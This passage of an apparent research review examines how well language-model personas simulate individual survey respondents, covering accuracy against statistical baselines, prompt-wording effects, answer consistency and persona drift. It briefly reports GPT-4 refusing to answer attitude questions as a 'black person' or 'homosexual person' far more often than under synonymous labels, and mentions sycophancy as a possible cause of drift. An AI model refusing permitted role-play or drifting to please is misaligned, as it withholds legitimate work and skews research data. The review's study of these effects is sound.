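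The third step compared each model's answers with the typical answer for the profile and with the actual person's answer. The correlation with the typical answer was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, higher than the 0.44 for people's own answers. The models' correlations with the actual person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26, respectively.

No model could recover the whole of a person's answer from such a profile. But the models must also be giving the wrong weight to what the profiles contain, because the regression used the same profiles and its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44. The models rely heavily on items that sound like the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers but 25% in people's, where country was the best guide.

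These figures suggest that the models don't predict individuals or imitate a sample well. Predicting the average answer for each person's profile gives the smallest squared error, and these predictions would have about 0.19 in the table's first row and 0 in the second. A realistic sample of people would have 0.19 and 0.81. Gemini's answers differ too much between profiles to be the best predictions, and too little among people with the same profile to be a realistic sample. The models' average answers were also off by about half a standard deviation. For instance, GPT-5-mini described 89% of respondents as "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% in the survey.

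Running the model several times does not reproduce the variety in people's answers. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for each of 1,000 profiles, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the profiles don't explain.

The researchers also hid the three most influential items in the profile for each question. This removed about half of the variance the profile had explained. GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining items, but this replaced only 14–19% of what the hidden items had contributed. The most common option's share of the answers rose from 45% to 55%. Hiding facts about people from a model doesn't make the people more alike, so a realistic sample of answers would have stayed as varied as before.

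The study covers only two inexpensive models. Its prompts described each respondent as a "consumer", which is an odd way to introduce questions about immigration, and the profiles left out party affiliation and earlier political opinions.

### People with unexpected combinations of views

Over-determination is worst for people whose views don't usually go together. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, the profile explained five times as much of the variance in its answers as in people's answers. Two thirds of the variance explained in the model's answers came from how much the person valued following rules. The model would probably give the wrong answer for someone who follows rules but doesn't think children should learn obedience.

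The models' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. Suchecki and Florès estimated that describing the answers to all 15 questions would take nearly ten independent patterns for people but about five for the models. Knowing a few of a persona's answers therefore reveals more about the rest than it would for a real person, and surprising combinations are less likely.

Park and colleagues found the same problem with political ideology, and a partial remedy. Among their participants, the average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26, so ideology accounted for about 7% of the variation in the attitude. For demographic personas, the correlation was 0.57, or 32% of the variation. A sample of such personas would contain far too few conservatives who want higher taxes on the rich. For personas based on interviews and survey answers, the correlation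 fell to 0.38, or about 14% of the variation, which is still twice the share among the human participants.

A model can also give more weight to the label than to the unexpected parts of a person's record, as happened when Wang, Shan and Ku shuffled the demographic profiles. Park and colleagues tested whether a longer record could prevent this by checking whether each persona agreed more with the real person or with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Personas built from the person's own short paragraph agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those built from the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

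In the Dutch study, personas were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, so a digital twin is least reliable for the people a demographic profile describes worst. This alone doesn't prove that the models stereotype people, since rare patterns are hard for any method to predict.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Park and colleagues found that a detailed record improves a persona considerably, while Peng and colleagues found that it adds almost nothing beyond demographics. One likely reason is that Park's records were more closely related to the questions. Park's personas answered survey questions about politics, religion and family after receiving answers to similar questions or an interview on those subjects. Peng's twins had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms from personality and reasoning tests.

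The economic games in Park's study support this explanation. Personas given only demographics missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Personas given interviews and survey answers missed by 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The interviews and survey answers helped predict attitudes but not what people did with money, a result much like Peng's.

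The two teams also scored answers differently. Park's survey score counts only exact matches, whereas Peng's accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, which can hide large differences in how well personas capture the differences between people. On the question about lack of control, for example, using the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but raised accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

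Even correlations are not always comparable between studies. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park's study calculated them across questions for each person, whereas they calculated them across people for each question. Suppose Anna rates honesty 9 and gambling 2, Ben rates them 8 and 1, and each person's twin answers 8 and 2. Across the two questions, each twin correlates perfectly with its person. But the twins are identical, so they don't capture how Anna differs from Ben.

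The choice of baseline also matters. In an earlier test, twins built from the same 500 questions reached 88% of people's own consistency, but that test did not compare them with demographic personas. Peng and colleagues made this comparison and found that most of the twins' apparent success did not depend on the detailed record.

The use of newer models explains less of the disagreement between the studies. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still got modest results. In Park's study, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the interview personas' score from 85% to 87% of people's own consistency.

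A smaller study suggests that models have trouble with new circumstances even when the subject is familiar. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model identified their current beliefs 78% of the time. When the researchers posed new hypothetical situations, the best model predicted people's responses 69% of the time, while people's own answers were 86% consistent after two weeks.

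Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy in the new situations, and one model's accuracy fell from 62% to 59% as it received more of the conversation. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether someone's view would change only 49% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right in 89% of cases. An interview may show what someone believes and which arguments appeal to them without showing how much it would take to change their mind.

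## Which details of the prompt change the answers?

Results from Park's and Peng's teams suggest that even a long record helps little unless it bears on the question. Anyone writing a persona prompt has to decide which facts about the person to state, how to word them, and which questions a persona can usefully answer.

### Facts that predict the answer

A persona can make a model's answers more accurate only if the facts in it are related to those answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how strong that relationship is among people. They used ten sets of people's ratings of short texts, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. The raters' personal characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in nine of the sets and 10.6% in the other. The text itself usually mattered far more. By contrast, voters' characteristics,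 including their attitudes and habits, explained 72% of the variance in their votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

On four of the sets, models predicted the individual ratings with and without a persona. Adding the persona improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. With it, GPT-4 was slightly worse at predicting how toxic people would find a tweet.

Hu and Collier then varied how much the persona could explain. They chose 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, paired each with a smaller and a larger set of facts, and had models answer as 600 of the respondents. The models' predictions were more accurate when the facts were better predictors of people's answers in an ordinary regression. One of the best models, with 70 billion weights, captured about 81% of the variance that the regression explained. But when the facts explained less than a tenth of the variance in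 people's answers, the models' predictions often explained none of it. A researcher who has some human answers can therefore run a regression first to check whether a persona is worth trying.

### Who should choose the facts?

A general survey may record several hundred facts about each person, too many to weigh by hand. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of choosing five of them for the persona prompt. The study used two American and two German surveys, with 20 questions to predict in each. Six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered every question in the role of each participant, and the researchers compared the resulting distribution of answers with the real one.

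The simplest method worked best. It selects the five other answers from participants that correlate most strongly with their answers to the question. Two of the other methods asked the model to choose, either by picking five facts from the full list or by scoring each fact from 0 to 100. Both did worse, and the model's choices changed from run to run. When models picked from the list, the fact they chose most often appeared in only about 15% of runs for the smallest models and in 57% for the largest Llama model.

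The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the correlation method needs people's answers to the same question the personas are supposed to answer. A pollster with a new question would have to use data on a similar one. Fröhling and colleagues also didn't test five randomly chosen facts, so their results don't show how much the choice of facts matters overall.

Models may choose details badly because they favour facts that sound relevant over facts that predict the answer, as they did in the European study by Suchecki and Florès. Personal values accounted for more than half of what the profile explained in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential item, the second most influential took its place on 13 of 15 questions.

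A person's country can be very informative, even though it seems less relevant to most of those questions. Suchecki and Florès cite another study of the same survey, in which adding the country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

### Details that should make no difference

Irrelevant facts in a prompt can make answers less accurate, so adding more facts is not a safe way to avoid the choice. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some prompts began by telling the model its name, such as Gustavo, or its favourite colour. Neither detail should affect the answers, but in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. These details significantly affected 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the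 model and the kind of detail. The score records the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so a typical name lowers accuracy less.

Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse. These tasks all have answer keys, but opinion questions don't, so a researcher would see only that the answer had changed. A name would also be harder to call irrelevant on an opinion question, since it may suggest a person's gender or ethnicity.

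Any change of wording can move a model's answers a little, so a study has to separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the wording. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Seven models filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism. For every model and attitude, scores varied more among the personas than among the paraphrases, so the personas had an effect beyond that of rewording. But the choice of paraphrase still made a significant difference in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the choice of persona.

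Labels with almost the same meaning could have very different effects. On the attitude questions, GPT-4 refused to answer as a "black person" five times as often as it refused to answer as an "african-american person". It refused to answer as a "homosexual person" three times as often as a "gay person". If a researcher drops refusals from the data, the choice of label can determine which groups are missing.

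### Questions on which people differ

Personas also work better for some questions than for others. Fröhling and colleagues tested whether this depends on response variation, meaning how much people's answers to a question differ. For questions whose options have no order, they measure it with entropy, which is higher when it is harder to guess a randomly chosen person's answer. They divide it by the largest value possible for that number of options, so the result runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers are evenly spread:

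H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, and n is the number of options. Suppose 90% of people answer yes and 10% answer no. The sum is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47. With two options, log₂ n is 1, so the response variation is 0.47. An even split would give 1. In the 2024 General Social Survey, the question of whether schools should teach sex education scored 0.35. The question of whether discrimination is the main cause of differences in jobs, income and housing between Black and white Americans scored 0.9998.

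Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the options, so it is the same for a public split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" as for one split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree". For ordered scales, the researchers therefore use dissention, which also takes account of how far answers lie from the average. On a five-point scale, an even split between the two ends scores 1, while an even split between two neighbouring options scores about 0.19.

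From each survey, the researchers took the ten questions with the lowest response variation and the ten with the highest, half of them ordered and half not. The models' distributions were closer to people's on the high-variation questions when the prompt included personas, and on the low-variation questions when the prompt was plain.

If a model always gives the most common answer, its total variation distance from the public is 0.1 on a question that splits 90/10 and 0.5 on one that splits evenly. This helps explain the result for the plain prompt. Repeating the most common answer works well when nearly everyone agrees, and a persona can then only move the model away from it. When people disagree, the model has to vary its answers from person to person, and personas give it a basis for doing so.

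Fröhling and colleagues ran the plain prompt once for each participant, but chat models often give the same answer every time, so the plain prompt is a weak baseline on divisive questions. Some of the personas' advantage may therefore come from varying the prompts rather than from the facts in them. That would fit Wang, Shan and Ku's finding that a random respondent's profile improved the totals about as much as the right one. Fröhling and colleagues' measure can't separate the two explanations because it compares only the totals, so swapping all the profiles among the participants would have left the score unchanged.

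Some results from the German General Social Survey did not fit this pattern. The Llama models did better on its high-variation questions when given a plain prompt, and the Qwen models did better on its low-variation questions with some ways of choosing facts. The pattern held in the other German survey, so the country does not seem to be the cause of these exceptions.

Even when raters disagree a lot, a persona may not help much if their characteristics explain little of the disagreement, as with toxic tweets. Hu and Collier found the largest gains from personas on texts where raters often disagreed but only by a step or so, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Gains were smaller where ratings spanned the whole scale, perhaps because the persona would have had to move the model much further from its default.

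### Labels, names and interviews

Researchers can state the same facts about a persona in several ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found three common ways of giving a persona's gender and ethnicity: a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category with its value ("a person of gender female"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They combined each of these with three ways of introducing the role: telling the model "You are" such a person, asking it to "think of" one, or presenting the facts as answers in an interview.

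Five open models answered 100 Pew questions as members of eight groups under all nine combinations. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the real groups' answers and those of the best model, OLMo-2 7B. Random answers have a distance of 0.25.

| | "You are ..." | "Think of ..." | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and surname | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
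| Category and value | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The interview format brought a small improvement, but only when the prompt stated the person's gender and ethnicity outright. The choice of model mattered much more. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama gave one option a probability above 0.999, but no real group answers so uniformly. It was good at identifying the option most of a group preferred, so its poor score mainly reflects overconfidence.

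Wording had a larger effect on free text. When the personas described themselves, names and interviews led to fewer stereotyped words than labels did, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for nonwhite personas. Labels also caused some Hispanic personas to reply in a language other than English, although all the prompts were in English. But models can misread names. One model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

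### A statistical benchmark for individual answers

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, by Huang and Lee, examines layout more closely. They had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answer two questions as 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. One asked, on a five-point scale, whether vaccines are safe. The other asked how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, with the options "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any". Each prompt gave the person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party.

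Huang and Lee measured agreement with weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa treats every wrong answer alike, but the weighted version squares the number of steps between the model's answer and the person's, so a miss by two steps counts four times as much as a miss by one. The formula is κ = 1 − E/D, where E is the average squared error and D is the average squared error we would expect if the model's answers had the same average and spread but were unrelated to people's. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated answers score 0.

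As a benchmark, they fitted an ordered logit model, a regression for ordered answers, to the same six facts. It turns each person's facts into a single score s and calculates the probability of an answer at or below each option k as 1/(1 + e^(s − cₖ)), where the cutoffs cₖ are the same for everyone. If the cutoffs are 0 and 1.4, someone with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of answering "a great deal", 30% of "only some" and 20% of "hardly any". For someone with a score of 1, the chances are 27%, 33% and 40%. The benchmark predicts the most likely option, which is "a great deal" for the first person and "hardly any" for the second. The researchers always tested it on people they had left out when fitting it.

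The benchmark reached a weighted kappa of 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on government oversight. The language models scored between 0.14 and 0.43, and clearly lower than the benchmark in four of the six combinations of model and question. Like the statistical model in *Necessary for What?*, the benchmark was trained on other people's answers to the same question, but the only facts it used about the person were ones the language models also had.

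### Putting party first

The basic prompt described the person in casual sentences and mentioned party last. Huang and Lee tried moving party to the start or the middle, and rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record that listed the facts. The table shows how two of these changes affected results on the question about government oversight. A positive change in kappa means better agreement with individuals, and a negative change in Wasserstein distance means a better match with the group's distribution.

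| Change | Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party first | Kappa | +0.161 | +0.122 | +0.017 |
| Party first | Distance | −0.085 | −0.088 | −0.018 |
| Party first, formal list | Kappa | +0.180 | +0.134 | +0.073 |
| Party first, formal list | Distance | −0.129 | −0.009 | −0.065 |

Moving party to the front, without adding any information, clearly improved agreement for GPT and Claude. Party predicts answers to this question well, since 70% of the Democrats but only 18% of the Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the government. In a follow-up test, most of the formal prompt's gain in agreement came from its list, and the formal wording made little difference. The list and the new position may help because both make party easier to pick out, but Huang and Lee suggested this explanation only after seeing the results.

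Hu and Collier, by contrast, found that reordering and rewording the facts in a persona prompt hardly mattered. They tested this on toxicity ratings, where the facts explain little, and on presidential votes, where they explain so much that a model may pick up the relevant ones regardless of order or wording. They also used older models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Better for individuals, worse for the group

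The formal prompt on its own improved Claude's agreement with individuals on government oversight but moved its overall distribution of answers further from people's. The same prompt moved the other two models' distributions closer to people's.

To see how both can happen at once, suppose 50 of 100 people say yes and 50 say no. Under one prompt, a model says yes for 25 people from each group. Its total is right, but it matches only 50 people's answers, and its kappa is 0. Under another prompt, it says yes for all 50 people who said yes and for 30 of those who said no. It matches 70 people's answers, and its kappa is 0.4. But it reports 80% support when the true figure is 50%, because all 30 of its errors are yes answers for people who said no.

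Weighted kappa can rise when the errors get larger, because spreading out the predictions increases D. If E is 0.60 and D is 0.80, kappa is 0.25. If a new prompt raises E to 0.63 and D to 0.90, kappa rises to 0.30. Claude's results were similar. Averaged over the three positions for party, the formal prompt raised its kappa by 0.046, but also raised its squared error by 0.017 and its distance from the real distribution by 0.036. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, the squared error rose too.

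A pollster who wants a total and a company that wants to predict individual customers may therefore need different prompts, and neither can rely on a test designed for the other's purpose.

### What to look for in a persona study

A persona study should report how the model answers without a persona, because the persona may have made the answers worse. It also helps to include paraphrases of a neutral prompt, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did.

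A test of persona prompts should also include a statistical baseline that uses the same facts, or at least the overall human percentages. Even a crude baseline can be hard to beat. Suchecki and Florès describe a test in which Kumagae and Kaneko compared simulated sets of answers with those of real people on two American surveys. Six language models matched the real sets less closely than a program that drew each answer independently from the overall human percentages, without accounting for which answers tend to go together.

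A result from one prompt may not hold for another, even when the change looks trivial. When Huang and Lee gave income as a bracket instead of an exact figure in the casual prompt, the distribution of answers on vaccine safety moved further from people's for GPT and closer for Claude. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 57 attributes one at a time in seven base models and in post-trained versions, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used some of the questions to estimate how much post-training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then used this pattern to predict the effects on new questions. In all six models tested, after they reworded the prompt, estimating the pattern again gave better predictions than rescaling the old one. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often didn't make the predictions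 worse.

Patterns also transferred poorly between models. In OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the model's own pattern predicted its answers better than any of the six borrowed from other models. GPT-5.4-mini had all 340 people agreeing that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 34% disagreeing. The real figure for disagreement was 4%, so GPT-5.4-mini understated public doubt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 greatly overstated it. A study should therefore use several models as well as several wordings.

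When researchers try several prompts on a few hundred people, the prompt that scores best may do so partly by chance. They should choose the prompt using one group of people and test it on another.

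## Does a persona stay consistent?

If moving a fact within the prompt can change a persona's answer, a single answer is weak evidence of how the persona will answer next time. A persona can be consistent in any one of four ways without being consistent in the others. It can give the same answer when a researcher repeats a question, keep the same stance when the task changes from a survey to an essay, give answers to different questions that fit together as a person's do, or keep its stance through a long conversation.

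### Values that shift with the context

Some of the earliest evidence came from chats without a persona. Kovač and colleagues gave questionnaires written for people to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The questionnaires covered ten personal values (such as tradition and power), six cultural values (such as individualism) and the Big Five personality traits. Before each question, they placed an unrelated chat or the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on jazz or reggae. In another test, they formatted the question as a configuration file or computer code.

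The chats and the layouts significantly shifted the scores for every personal and cultural value, and the music paragraphs shifted nearly all of them. For example, the model scored lower on benevolence when the question was written as C++ code than when it was written as a chat message.

Kovač and colleagues call a model a superposition of perspectives, a term borrowed from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states at once until it is measured. On this view, a questionnaire score describes the model together with its prompt. The shifts in scores might instead have occurred because early chatbots were unreliable, in which case they should have faded as models improved.

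Models' choices still vary with the kind of text they are writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models made choices such as which of two countries had better vibes or was more democratic. Their choices differed significantly between settings in 37% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 15 of 60.

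A second experiment estimated how much the models valued 50 outcomes. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across settings, but the rate at which a model would trade one for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one region as worth two in another, a change of that size would raise that to about five. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature had far smaller effects.

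Some of these changes may be accurate imitation of people, who also write differently for a teacher than for Reddit. But imitation doesn't explain why the answers give benevolence less importance when the context is C++ code, since code gives people no reason to value it less.

### The same persona in different tasks

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tests whether a persona prompt keeps a model's stance consistent when the task changes. The prompts assigned five open models a mood, an occupation, a set of personality traits or a political position. Under each persona, the models answered survey questions, wrote a personal story and 20 Facebook updates, and chatted about daily life. GPT-4o judged which traits the texts expressed.

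The researchers scored consistency by entropy, so a persona that always comes across the same way scores 0.

| Assigned persona | Llama 3.3 70B | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.07 | 0.00–0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.23 | 0.21–0.42 |
| Personality traits | 0.27 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Political position | 0.40 | 0.36–0.70 |

Political personas had the lowest consistency scores in every model. But the score counts a text that expresses no clear political position as an even split, and the chat questions were about things like jobs and taste in music. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the personas often expressed no politics at all. Leaving politics out of an answer about music doesn't contradict a persona's views, so the scores make political personas look less consistent than they were. A stricter test would ask about the same issue in every format. Röttger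 and colleagues did this with models that had no persona, and found that the models reversed about a third of their positions between a forced choice and free text.

The personas were also consistent in traits that the prompts did not specify. When Llama 3.3 70B received only an occupation, the mood it expressed hardly varied (entropy 0.05), although real nurses and pilots differ in mood. Reusens and colleagues attribute this kind of consistency to stereotypes and to the models' default behaviour.

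A persona might also describe itself one way and act another. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had personas rate their own traits, such as assertiveness, then choose what to do in 30 scenarios and answer 18 open questions. For 75 celebrities and fictional characters, the traits shown in the scenarios correlated on average at 0.80 with the personas' self-ratings, but at only 0.57 with ratings from a website where fans vote on personalities. For the open questions, the figures were 0.71 and 0.52. The website's ratings are less specific, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Zhang and colleagues rightly call their measure a check of internal consistency, not fidelity, because a persona can act as it describes itself and still be wrong about the person or character.

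### The same answer every time

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used standard checks from psychometrics, the science of measuring traits and attitudes, to test whether questionnaire results from 37 models were meaningful. The models answered 68 questions about work and workplace change as Lithuanian employees, using 11 facts about each person. The researchers had real answers from 263 employees for comparison.

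The stability test ran 30 of the profiles 20 times each on 31 models. It measured reliability, the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs. If the personas' average answers have a variance of 0.6, and each persona's answers have a variance of 0.2 across runs, the reliability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The models scored between 0.52 and 0.93, with a median of 0.87. A published figure for people who answer twice is 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models scored at least that high. The comparison favours the models, because people's lives change between the two answers, while each run of a model starts from exactly the same text. Translating the questionnaire into English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating it in Lithuanian did. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests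 also changed the scores.

A model may answer consistently without reflecting the persona it was assigned. One question asks for agreement with "I don't like changes" on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 30 people whose profiles the models used, 8 answered 1, 13 answered 2, 8 answered 3 and one answered 4. GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 draws. Its average of 1.99 is close to the people's average of 2.07, but it gives the same answer for nearly every profile, so it can't distinguish people who like change from people who don't.

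The reliability formula can detect this problem. If the other eight draws were one step away from 2, only about a third of the tiny variance lies between personas, so reliability for this question is low even though almost all the answers are identical.

The formula can't detect when a model distinguishes people in the wrong way. Gemini 3 Flash gave very different answers for different profiles, and its answers for each profile were fairly consistent across runs. But they depended almost entirely on how relevant the person had found recent changes at work. The correlation between that relevance rating and dislike of change was −0.94 in Gemini's answers and only −0.14 among the 263 employees. One woman had rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance, but her score of 4 for disliking change was the highest in the group. Gemini answered 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs. Another woman had rated the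 changes 2 out of 10 for relevance and scored 3 for disliking change, but Gemini always answered 4 or 5 for her.

Across all the profiles, Gemini's answers to this question had a correlation of −0.10 with people's own answers. The best model reached only 0.26. Psychometricians distinguish between reliability, which means that a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A persona's answers can be consistent without matching those of the people it represents.

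### Answers that fit together

Correlations between questions show whether answers fit together. In a realistic sample, these correlations should be as strong as they are among people and link the same questions.

In *The Average Patient* (2026), seventeen models answered a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression as simulated patients. People with severe depression score higher on nearly every symptom, which makes all the symptoms correlate, so the researchers removed the effect of the total score and examined which symptoms still went together. They then scored how closely the resulting pattern matched that of 41,714 American adults, with 1 being a perfect match. Samples of real people scored between 0.53 and 0.77, and the models scored between 0.13 and 0.61. The simulated patients also differed from one another less than real people do, and adding enough random noise to correct this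 lowered the models' scores to between 0.01 and 0.12.

In the Lithuanian data, the models' answers were more consistent with one another than the employees' answers were. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to the first audit, reports an average correlation between questions of 0.36 for the typical generative model and 0.22 for the employees. The first audit also found that the models' answers often failed to distinguish separate qualities, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping out beyond them. By a standard test, 67% of such pairs were indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with 33% in people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a profile to one idea, such as "hardworking", and answer every question to match, but they have not tested this.

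When personas answer related questions more consistently than people do, they make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether questions measure the same thing. For k equally variable questions with an average correlation of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With five questions, a correlation of 0.22 gives an alpha of 0.59, and 0.36 gives 0.74. Many researchers want at least 0.7, so a draft questionnaire that would fail with people could pass with personas.

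Models' answers can also show effects that don't appear in human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven chains of influence, in which one attitude affects another through a third. The human data showed no significant effect for any of the seven, but the models' pooled answers showed a significant effect for four.

A simple statistical program can match the best models on these checks. It was fitted to the answers of 163 other employees and generated answers with the right frequencies and correlations, without any language model. On the audit's overall measure of similarity to the human data, the program scored 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the real answers of the people being simulated. However, unlike the models, the program had other people's answers to the same questions.

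Political personas have the same problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compares three models with three American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, so better models may not solve the problem.

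The paper explains the result with the political scientist Philip Converse's old finding that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold a consistent ideology. The models simulate a public in which almost everyone holds a consistent ideology.

### Why randomness is a poor remedy

Researchers have tried to weaken the correlations between personas' answers on different issues by using higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and backstories. These methods lower the correlations mainly by making the answers more random. Suppose the personas' underlying positions on two issues correlate at 0.6, while people's answers correlate at 0.3. If half the variance in the personas' answers on each issue is random, the correlation falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This matches the human figure, but the same persona may give a different answer when asked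 the same question again.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas* tests consistency on a survey that most participants answered again ten days later. The table shows results for Qwen 3.8 27B. Correlation error measures how far the correlations between all pairs of questions are from those in people's answers, and reliability is relative to the participants' reliability.

| Method | Correlation error | Reliability |
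|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.10 | |
| Existing methods | 1.46–1.87 | 0.33–0.59 |
| Existing methods, made to answer consistently | 2.24–2.54 | about 1 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

When the researchers make each persona's favourite option more probable, so that the persona repeats its answers about as often as people do, the existing methods again produce correlations that are much too strong. Without this adjustment, the methods seem to do well.

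The proposed alternative gives each persona lasting traits of its own. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and on which issues they are more liberal or conservative than others who share their politics. The program draws these traits at random and gives people who rarely follow politics more issues on which they differ. The method also adjusts the answers to match real percentages for each party, so it still needs a survey of people. Its errors are still larger than the differences between two human samples, but the personas consistently differ from their party on particular issues.

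### Drift in long conversations

A persona prompt usually comes at the start of a conversation, and later text can pull the model away from it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions, such as replying in French or being joyful. At each round, they substituted a test question to check whether the chatbot still followed its instruction.

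Within eight rounds of conversation, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction much less and had begun to adopt its partner's. The researchers suspected that the cause lay in the attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight. In a smaller model, the instruction's share of that weight dropped with every new turn. Increasing that share reduced the drift, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests sycophancy as another possible cause, since a model that has learned to please may gradually move toward whatever the other speaker seems to expect. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) found more drift in larger models.

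Newer models can handle longer conversations, but their personas still drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, as they played eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the model had tasks to do. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and toward the answers they gave without a persona. The conversations fit easily within the context windows, so the models still had the persona instruction. Lu and colleagues found that the default Assistant also drifts, and that its activations move furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

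If political personas fade the same way, a model assigned a conservative persona could give conservative answers at first and later return to its usual, more liberal ones. This is a guess, because these studies tested characters, languages and formats, not opinions on public issues. Hundred-round conversations are also extremely rare in practice.

Training can reduce drift. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied simulated patients, students and chat partners, which often broke character. For example, a patient with depression might become cheerful after one kind remark. The researchers measured consistency in three ways: whether each line fits the persona prompt, whether it contradicts an earlier line, and whether the model still answers questions about the persona correctly. They had another model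 do the scoring and used the scores as rewards in training, which cut inconsistency by more than 55%.

But these measures can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose a persona defends car-free streets for ten lines, hears a good objection, and opposes them for the next ten. Each of the last ten lines contradicts an earlier one, so only 9 of the 19 lines after the first count as consistent, for a score of 0.47. A persona that gave in for no reason would score the same. Training a model with this score as the reward could therefore stop simulated students from learning and simulated patients from getting better.

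### When inconsistency is a fault

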